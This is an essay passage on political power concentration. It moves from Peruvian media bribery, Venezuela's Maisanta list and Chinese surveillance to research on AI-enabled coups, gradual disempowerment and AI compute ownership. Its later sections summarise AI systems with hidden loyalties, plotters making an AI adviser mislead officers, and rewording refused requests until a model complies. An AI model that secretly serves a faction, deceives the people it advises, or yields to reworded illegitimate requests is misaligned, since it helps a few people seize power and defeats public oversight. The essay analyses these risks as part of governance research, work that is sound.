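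The size of a bribe is therefore a poor measure of importance on its own. Suppose silence on television and a majority in Congress were each worth $6 million a month to Montesinos. If he needed all five channels, each could hold out for a large share of that money. If he needed any ten politicians, and they knew it, they would undercut one another until their votes sold for little more than their reputations were worth to them. Television would cost him far more, even though he valued the two equally. Channel owners were also richer than judges, so it took more money to tempt them, although their heavy debts probably lowered the price.

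McMillan and Zoido's better argument concerns what the checks do for each other. Let V(M, J) be the value of controlling the media (M = 1 if he controls them, 0 if not) and the judges (J, likewise). They propose that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

Obedient judges are useful to a ruler only if the ruler already controls television, which could otherwise expose them. As in Weingast's game, citizens need to know that others have also seen a violation before they can resist it together. A newspaper with 80,000 readers can inform them of the violation, but when a channel with two million viewers reports it, they also know that many others have heard.

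Montesinos once used a cruder method to control a television channel. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's suspiciously large income. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a channel. A friendly judge then handed the channel to more cooperative shareholders. But crowds demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops protested and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. After that, owners knew that seizing a channel would provoke a backlash, which strengthened their position when they negotiated a price.

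One cable channel, Channel N, never took a bribe. It had an audience only in the tens of thousands and belonged to *El Comercio*, a profitable old newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman released a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to join Fujimori's party. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and the big channels then broadcast it too, despite threats from Montesinos. He and Fujimori fled the country within weeks of each other, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan that November.

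Peruvians already widely believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election that May, so the tape may have brought down a government that was already failing. Still, bribes of more than $3 million a month had protected Montesinos much less than he thought.

### Venezuela's list of signatures

A broadcaster sends everyone the same message. With a database, a government can treat each citizen differently.

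Venezuela's 1999 constitution let voters demand a referendum on removing the president if 20 percent of them signed a petition. Starting in late 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions, and about 4.7 million people signed at least one. The first two failed on legal grounds. The third led to a referendum in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 percent of the vote.

Votes in the referendum were secret, but signatures on the petitions weren't. A billboard in Caracas carried the warning "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, published the signers' names on his website. In 2004, a computer program called Maisanta combined the list from the third petition with the electoral roll and records of who took part in government social programmes. The program covered 12.4 million voters, and copies of it spread through the public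 sector after the referendum.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues obtained the program and used it to measure the punishment in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011). They matched voters to people in the national household survey by birth date, sex and district, then compared signers with non-signers before and after the referendum. Signers' earnings fell by 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

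Signers were better educated than average and had earned more to begin with, so a change in the economy that hurt such people could have caused the same drop in earnings. But in their 2009 working paper, Hsieh and colleagues found no significant drop among non-signers with similar schooling or in similar occupations and industries. Stronger evidence comes from people who signed only the first or second petition, and so were not listed as signers in Maisanta. They had no measurable loss, while signers of the third petition lost about 9 percent of their earnings.

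Some of the punishment may have started before the program spread, since the signers' names were already public in 2003 and 2004. In the working paper, signers of the third petition were already earning about 3 percent less in those years, and signers in general had begun to move into informal work, which usually pays worse and offers less security. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that Venezuela had ended the contracts of three employees of its border council in March 2004 because they had signed.

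The government had this power over people because it employed so many of them. About 17 percent of workers in the survey had public-sector jobs before the petitions. From 2005, signers became 1.7 percentage points less likely to have one, a drop of roughly a tenth. In the researchers' 2008 survey of 1,248 people, about one in ten of those who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics had played a part, and others refused to answer.

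The working paper includes a simple model of how such threats deter people. A voter signs if

T > πP

where T is what it is worth to her to oppose Chávez publicly, π is the chance that he stays in power, and P is the punishment she expects if he does. Suppose T is worth $200 and π is 0.6. She signs if the punishment would cost her $300, because the expected loss is only $180. If it would cost $400, the expected loss is $240 and she stays at home. A government that looks likely to win can therefore deter more people with the same threat.

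In April 2005 Chávez publicly told officials to bury Tascón's list. But when opponents tried to recall his successor, Nicolás Maduro, in 2016, one of Maduro's senior allies gave several ministries 48 hours to remove managers who had signed the petition. The electoral council suspended it that October. The study doesn't show how many people the earlier punishments discouraged, and we can't infer this from Chávez's re-election in 2006, because rising oil revenue had given him plenty to spend on his supporters.

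### Facial recognition in China

People who sign a petition choose to give their names, but cameras can identify people who merely attend a protest. This makes it more dangerous to join a crowd, so citizens have a harder time finding out how many others are angry.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to suppress unrest and whether it works. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. After unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city), its security agencies bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

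Fast-growing cities may have more protests and also buy more software, without one causing the other. To account for this, the researchers used rain and wind, which affect whether people protest but should have little direct effect on what the police buy. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases.

They tested the effect on later protests in a similar way. Weather that normally makes protests more likely led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Purchases by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, so the result probably isn't due to some general advantage of places that buy a lot of AI. Agencies with more of the technology also hired fewer police and shifted their hiring towards desk jobs.

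The companies that supplied the technology also benefited. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had released 48.6 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts bring in money and can also give a company data that no private customer could supply. For example, one police system in Heilongjiang province had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology makes the next protest easier to suppress.

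The weather test is weaker than it looks. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has catalogued nearly 200 other things that studies have linked to the weather, from crime to economic output, and any of them might affect what a police force buys. The records of unrest come from news reports in China, which censors the news, although the researchers found similar counts in other sources. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

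Later events in China suggest that surveillance doesn't prevent protest. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data and facial recognition to find participants afterwards, and the crowds soon dispersed. Yet within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, a decision the protests may have hastened. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 937 acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2024, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Most such incidents concern unpaid wages or unfinished homes and don't threaten the government.

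In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends mostly on people. He estimates that around one percent of the population act as informants. If he is right, the cameras make a very large organisation more effective, and a government that bought the same equipment but had no such informants would get less from it.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up study by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Those imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. Which came first is unclear, since a government that plans to weaken its courts may also want better surveillance.

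### The president and the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman had come across the project as a senator investigating war spending, but agreed to leave it alone when the secretary of war asked him to. He received his first full briefing about two weeks after he became president in April 1945.

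The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons programme from the army to a civilian commission. It made the government the only legal owner of the material for bombs, and let the president decide when the armed forces would receive weapons. It also made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it. A joint committee of Congress could supervise the commission, but the committee's members couldn't tell voters much of what they learned.

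This secrecy also protected the commission from criticism. In the 1950s it assured people living downwind of the Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger. Congress didn't agree to compensate them until 1990.

The act did not specify who could order a nuclear attack, but Truman had already told the army on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, not to drop another bomb without his permission. A 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. Truman wanted to restrain the generals, but his rule concentrated power in the president once missiles shortened the time for a decision. A Soviet missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave the president ten minutes or less to decide. The defence secretary can advise but has no veto. Congress still has the de jure power to declare war, but in a nuclear crisis the president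 has nearly all the de facto power.

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that this authority transformed the whole presidency by accustoming Americans to secrecy and to a permanent emergency that only one person could manage. Elaine Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because a president can use them without persuading Congress or a large army of citizens to fight.

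The effects of the bomb are hard to separate from those of the large permanent military that the United States kept after 1945. Truman needed infantry and aircraft when he sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress for a vote. Presidents also didn't always keep nuclear decisions to themselves. Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him.

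Until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, only the United States had one, but this does not seem to have helped President Truman politically at home. In November 1946 voters gave the Republicans both houses of Congress. A few months later Congress proposed the constitutional amendment that limits presidents to two terms. Truman only narrowly won the 1948 election.

The monopoly also gave the United States less control over other countries than some people had hoped or feared. Within days of the attack on Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for forcing the world to accept a single government, according to an editor's note from McMaster University (2019). The Soviet Union nevertheless tightened its control over eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal. Even Britain, a close ally, decided in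 January 1947 to build its own bomb, after the 1946 act cut it off from research that British scientists had contributed to.

Part of the explanation is that the American arsenal was tiny, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army was already in the middle of Europe. Truman also rejected proposals for a preventive war. These four years are therefore a weak test of what a government might do with a longer and larger lead.

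### Was Orwell right about costly weapons?

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the English writer George Orwell wrote that the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He considered tanks and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles and hand grenades democratic ones.

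Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have brought back barbarism, or ended the centralised police state. But the actual bomb required an industry that only three or four countries could afford. He expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world and tacitly agree never to bomb one another, while the people under them lost all power to revolt. He called this a "cold war", a term that the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) credits him with coining.

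Much of his forecast about relations between states was right. Eight decades later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. He was much less accurate about people without nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, during a war against Algerian rebels, and Algeria won its independence two years later. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. Democracy also became far more common during the nuclear age.

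A government can destroy a rebellious city with a nuclear weapon, but it can't use one to find the rebels, collect taxes or restart the factories. In terms of Przeworski's model, using one at home would raise the damage from a fight (*a*) so much that the winner would have little left to govern. A threat to use one against a strike or protest is hard to believe for the same reason.

The clearest example is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters included the defence minister, and they cut President Mikhail Gorbachev off from the nuclear command system for three days. The coup failed because officers would not storm the Russian parliament building through a crowd of civilians. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up, though it still had tens of thousands of warheads.

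Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and ordinary people got the vote only centuries after the longbow, which suggests that the rule works slowly at best. Having nuclear weapons also seems to have had little effect on a country's form of government. China was a dictatorship before its first test and remained one. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the next year Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and jailed opponents, but she called an election in 1977, lost, and left office.

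Cost is an even worse guide to the political effects of technologies that aren't weapons. Millions of Germans could afford radio sets, but the sets could only receive, so whoever controlled the transmitters decided what people heard. A protester can film a policeman with a cheap phone camera, but usually only the police can identify people by searching a national database of faces. Maisanta cost almost nothing to copy and ran on an ordinary office computer, but it was dangerous to the people listed in it because the officials who looked up their identity numbers could also decide whether they kept their jobs.

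## Could AI let a small group rule without wide cooperation?

An official had to look up a person's name in the Maisanta list and act on it before that person could lose a job. Some officials could have quietly ignored the list. Rulers have always depended on people who might refuse to cooperate in this way, and some researchers fear that advanced AI will end that dependence.

The argument has three premises: rulers need many people to carry out their orders, AI could do those people's work, and a few people could control the AI. If all three are true, soldiers who refuse to fire and workers who stay home could no longer stop a ruler.

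The most detailed version of this argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought researches the transition to advanced AI. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and can control robots able to replace soldiers and labourers.

### From reluctant people to obedient machines

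History supports the premise that rulers need other people's cooperation, but they may not need it from very many people. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed because officers wouldn't attack a crowd of civilians. Yet Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A plotter needs some soldiers to help and the rest to stand aside, which is much easier to arrange than the active support of a whole army.

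AI will probably replace informants and clerks before it replaces soldiers. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in its last years, which together made roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that a government could instead assign an AI agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. Governments also have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have officials examine every opponent's tax returns in detail while leaving his friends alone.

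Replacing soldiers and factory workers also requires good robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. But these robots can't yet do everything a person can, so a low hourly cost wouldn't by itself let a ruler replace an army.

The third premise would be a big change from the present. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one percent. Human labour is also dispersed, because each worker decides whether to turn up. But a company that owns an AI model can run millions of copies of it, and if the training works, they will all follow the same instructions.

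In Przeworski's model, a party gains by seizing power if its chance of winning elections is below (1 − a)q, where q is its chance of winning the resulting fight and a is the share of later income the fight destroys. If q is 50 percent and a is 30 percent, the threshold is 35 percent. AI soldiers would raise a ruler's q, and AI workers would lower a by reducing the damage from strikes. If AI raised q to 90 percent and cut a to 10 percent, the threshold would be 81 percent, so even a party that expected to win four elections in five would gain by seizing power.

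The model is less informative about company executives, who don't expect to win elections but have a lot to lose if a plot fails. Suppose an executive values her present position at 40 and absolute power at 100, and a failed coup would leave her with nothing. She would gain by trying only if her chance of success were above 40 percent. AI could raise that chance, or it could make her so rich and influential under the existing rules that a coup wasn't worth the risk.

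Human accomplices would have their own reason to refuse to help. Forethought points out that a new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, so they could put little trust in his promises to share power. A general who foresaw this might oppose automating the army, or he might seize power himself while he still had troops who obeyed him.

### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought describes three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. One is that an office-holder might openly make AI systems loyal to himself. In the report's example, an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots follow it.

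A small group could come to rule this way without anyone planning a coup. A president is entitled to give many orders, and officials may not trust an AI system to decide which ones are unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, even judges may disagree about who is in charge.

A second risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the army or a ministry while secretly favouring someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that built it. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing. Hiding a loyalty could become easier once AI does most of the work of building new AI, because fewer people would be able to notice. Detection methods may also improve, but auditors could still fail if their own AI is weaker than the system they are checking.

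The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. They might use it to plan a campaign, find legal loopholes, break into military computers or design weapons, even if nobody had put AI in charge of an army. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month delay would give a company a lead equal to five years of research at the old pace.

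Each of these makes the others more dangerous. For example, an executive whose AI staff never questioned an order could more easily hide a loyalty in the systems the company sold to the government.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter article about the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this danger with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. The steps are nearly the same, except that here a small group controls the AI and uses it to take power. Better methods for making AI do what its owners want would therefore reduce the danger of AI seizing power for itself, but might increase the danger of a small group seizing power with it.

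### How much of an army would have to be automated?

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that the US military will hand over enough control to make a takeover possible. He once commanded a company with about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People operate most military equipment, which is generally under guard and not connected to the internet. Even drones that use AI usually need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

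Armies also replace old equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's system for commanding nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

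Steckler's argument is about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, and it is weaker against a human plotter. A president doesn't have to break into a guarded base if the guards already take his orders. Forethought also argues that a plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

That precedent is less worrying than it sounds, because soldiers in other units usually stayed in their barracks when they expected the coup to succeed or didn't want to fight fellow soldiers, and they might be more willing to fire on robots. A plotter would still have to influence what they believed to keep them in their barracks. Forethought imagines a scenario in which officers all rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters make it tell each officer that the coup already has wide support.

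Slow adoption of AI gives a country time to notice the danger and write rules. But it could also widen the gap between an AI company and the country's parliament, courts and election commission. The company's AI might improve every month while the officials who supervise it need two years to buy new software.

### Losing power without a coup

A small group could also gain control while elections and courts carried on as before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how a handful of people might end up making the important political decisions, partly by shaping what everyone else reads and believes. According to her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar thinks gradual changes like this deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power. Existing checks and balances were designed for decisions made at human speed. A committee that takes a year to hold hearings on an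 AI system may finish after the developer has replaced that system several times.

In this scenario, voters would keep their de jure power but lose most of their de facto power, much as in Acemoglu and Robinson's captured democracy. Soldiers would have no obvious moment to refuse an illegal order, because no general would have to give one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could let a small group rule without wide cooperation even if nobody seeks power. A company that keeps its human workers loses business to one that uses cheaper AI, and governments, media companies and armies face similar pressure to replace people. People might vote for restrictions to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which helps them automate further.

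The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* might not leave any small group in charge. Chief executives could hand decisions over to AI one by one, because those who didn't would fall behind, until they couldn't change course either. The paper is therefore mostly about humanity as a whole losing control, which could happen with or without a period of rule by a few.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies and states have reliably served human interests only because they needed people to take part. "Only" may be too strong, since Britain and the United States didn't take away the vote when they ended conscription. But both countries still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so the example doesn't refute the claim.

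The clearest way a government might stop needing its citizens is by no longer depending on their taxes. In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If most people lost their jobs and the government got its revenue from taxes on AI companies, Kulveit and colleagues expect that it would have little incentive to represent citizens. In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that some scholars blame for dictatorship in oil states.

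Researchers still argue about how much oil harms democracy, and some differences between oil and AI make AI look more dangerous, while others make it look less so. Oil states still need guards and foreign workers, whom AI might replace. Oil also brings in money without taking away citizens' other jobs, whereas AI could make a government rich by replacing the workers whose taxes used to fund it. But an oil ruler often controls the wells from the start, while private companies own most of the leading AI models. Voters in a democracy could tax those companies, as Norwegians did with oil, but they would have to do it while their own work still mattered to the economy.

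### Can a ruler manufacture a majority?

Cheaper persuasion might let a ruler win votes while largely ignoring what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies but can pay to change people's minds. In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies, and which one it prefers depends on changing circumstances.

Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones. In his numerical examples, moving a share x of the public costs kx², where k measures how expensive persuasion is. An elite that isn't thinking ahead will pay for a shift only if kx² is no more than H, so the largest shift worth buying is √(H/k). If H is 1, the results are:

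| Cost of persuasion (k) | Largest shift worth buying | Majority a rival won't try to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 percentage points | 70% |
| 6.25 | 40 percentage points | 90% |
| 1 | Any | None |

A single elite that thinks ahead doesn't know which policy it will want next, so it benefits from a public that is evenly divided and cheap to sway either way. Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion further from an even split. Even if 80 percent of people already agree with the elite, it may benefit from changing some of their minds. The cheaper persuasion is, the faster the elite moves opinion towards the middle.

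Competition can reverse this. Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. A divided public is dangerous for whoever governs, because the rival can easily win over a majority. The current rulers may prefer to build a majority of 70 percent, which their rival won't find worth the effort to overturn. But if persuasion becomes easy enough, no majority is safe, and in Kunievsky's simulations opinion tends towards an even split again.

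The model shows how majority rule could survive as a procedure but stop restraining an elite. It doesn't show that AI is persuasive enough for this to happen. It also leaves out much of democracy, since the two elites alternate on a fixed schedule whatever voters think of them, and only the one in power can influence opinion. Real audiences resist some messages more than others, as the mixed results of Nazi radio propaganda suggest, so a ruler who can send messages easily could still find some opinions hard to change.

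### A 23 percent chance?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what those controlling it intend.

The chance of this outcome depends heavily on these assumptions. Someone who gave a 60 percent chance to both holding would put the overall chance at about 14 percent, plus the chance that at least one assumption fails and the outcome happens anyway.

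Nonplus attributes most of this risk to scenarios in which a head of government takes part. In the two most likely scenarios, a dictatorship overtakes democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percent of the risk, mainly because their own government would probably notice their growing power and could stop them.

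These figures are largely one person's judgement. Nonplus says the ranges are wide and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a judgement into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence about the parts. It can also make small disagreements look large. If a seizure of power needed four independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance, the overall chance of success would be 24 percent. At 50 percent each it would be 6 percent, and at 85 percent each, 52 percent.

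The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because others can check the reasons for it. Governments have police, courts and armies, and companies have buildings and data centres that those forces can enter. But a government can stop a company only if it notices in time. Forethought's report describes a company whose AI invents and builds weapons so quickly, and with so few human employees, that nobody outside finds out. The company would need very good robots and a lot of factory space, which are hard to hide.

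A government offers no such protection if its leader is part of the plot. This makes it hard to decide who should build the most powerful AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a government-led project, because company boards were never meant to govern political power and a chief executive might outwit or collude with them. But if heads of government are the greater danger, a government project could give the most likely plotter control of the best AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore advises governments not to centralise development in a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

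### Who would refuse instead of soldiers?

Competition between AI developers might partly prevent a small group from ruling alone. If several companies have AI of similar quality, none has a decisive advantage in hacking or planning, and a government can use one company's systems to monitor another's. This check weakens if one company gets far ahead, which could happen because the high cost of training a leading model and the low cost of serving another customer favour the largest firms. Competition also does little to restrain a president who has authority over all the companies.

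AI systems could also refuse illegitimate orders themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its AI model Claude should behave. It points out that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

A model that refused as reliably as the constitution asks might be a better check than human soldiers, who often obey. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, while people decide separately whether to refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 12 percent. If the plot instead needs 20 copies of a model that has a 90 percent chance of obeying, and the copies all behave the same way, the chance that all 20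 obey is still 90 percent.

A plotter can also reword a request that an AI system refuses and try again. If the model wrongly agrees to one request in a hundred, a plotter who tries a hundred wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting it to agree at least once. Asking a hundred generals would be far riskier, because one of them would probably report him. Developers can make repeated requests riskier by keeping records for other people to review, but the protection then depends on those people too.

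Someone must also decide what counts as illegitimate. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers enormous power. If AI instead deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Letting AI interpret the rules for itself avoids both problems, but the AI might accept a clever legal argument that no judge would. Military leaders may also refuse to buy weapons that can disobey them.

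A model trained to refuse to help a plotter is only a safeguard if the plotter has to use it. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer can also retrain a model later. Refusal is therefore most useful against people who can use a system but can't alter it, such as a minister using software from a company he doesn't control.

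### Could AI help the other side?

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) argues that how hard it is to exclude people from politics depends on the technology available to both the government and its opponents. Digital tools have helped opposition movements organise and broken large media companies' hold on information, but they have also given governments and big firms new ways to watch people.

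Some citizens already use software to watch politicians. In 2016 Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. Page also describes an experiment in which about 3,000 participants became better at telling true political information from false after using AI to investigate it. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search.

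These uses address the coordination problem in Weingast's and Fearon's models. An AI system that compared thousands of complaints could reveal that a government was cheating people one at a time. A parliament with a small staff could use AI to read every contract a ministry signs. But citizens would need AI that works for them, and the company that supplies it might favour its own interests or the government's. They would also need a way to act on what they learned, and exposing a ruler achieves less if he no longer needs anyone's votes, labour or obedience.

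AI might also weaken the motive for seizing power. Boix notes that an extra dollar usually matters less to people as they get richer, so economic growth can make the wealthy more willing to accept the taxes that voters impose. Owners also have less to fear from elections if they can move their assets abroad. If AI made everyone much richer, its owners might lose little by tolerating democracy. Greater wealth would do little to restrain people who want power for its own sake, however, and extreme inequality could make voters demand far higher taxes.

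Boix expects the outcome to differ between countries. In rich democracies, parties compete for the votes of people who lose their jobs, which gives governments a reason to help them. Poorer countries could lose factories as robots make it cheaper to produce goods close to customers in rich countries. Their governments would then have less money to help displaced workers and, because elections there are often weaker, less pressure to do so. AI would also make it easier for these governments to monitor opponents.

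## Who controls advanced AI now, and how has that control been used in politics?

Most of the strongest AI models come from a few American companies. These companies compete with one another and rent one another's computers, and the US government can take a model off the market. AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections during 2026, but the spending has achieved little so far. Government pressure on the companies produced results faster.

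### Who has the computing power?

Training and running an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and counting chips is easier than measuring influence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are expressed in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
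|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The ranges overlap so much that Google may have been ahead of OpenAI, and the order may have changed since. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that the leading developers together probably have less than half.

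Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon and also rents from SpaceX, so two of its suppliers are also its competitors.

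A supplier could in principle cripple a rival by refusing to renew its contract, much as Western Union ruined the *San Francisco Herald*. Anthropic is better protected than the *Herald* was because it has several suppliers, each of which would lose a very large customer. It would be less protected if the suppliers acted together or if a government gave them all the same order. The five largest owners are all American companies, so the US government is in the best position to give such an order.

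Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in influence is smaller than the gap in computing power, because businesses can download many Chinese models for free and run them on their own computers, which makes them less dependent on OpenAI or Google. The Record reported that month that two Republican committee chairs in the US House had named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using such models.

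Outsiders know even less about the models that developers keep to themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. Holding back a risky model may protect the public, but if the company's staff keep using it, they get the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for a coup.

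### What the AI boom is worth to its owners

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to its securities filing. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, and it had committed to spending about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing. Those commitments make it hard for Anthropic to ignore its investors or suppliers.

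Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a first listing. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner. At the end of the first day, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, some 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The shares fell 8.5 percent the next day, leaving the stakes worth less than the households' combined net worth. SpaceX's listing in June had already made Elon Musk the first trillionaire.

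Rattner's comparison is more dramatic than informative, because many poor households have debts that cancel out what they own, and the employees couldn't all sell at that price. It is more useful for judging what the rich can afford to spend on politics. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is about 0.04 percent of what Anthropic's staff held on the first day of trading, so people in the industry could afford to give far more.

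The boom also gives officials a reason to protect the industry even if nobody lobbies them, because a government that lets AI investment collapse might have to rescue the banks. Herbst quotes a Federal Reserve report from November 2026 that put the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and related borrowers at "close to $1 trillion". That figure includes exposure to utilities and private lenders, so the banks' exposure to AI itself is smaller.

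### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are small for such companies. The $7.5 million is less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's revenue alone, so Tullock's puzzle about why companies spend so little on politics applies to AI too.

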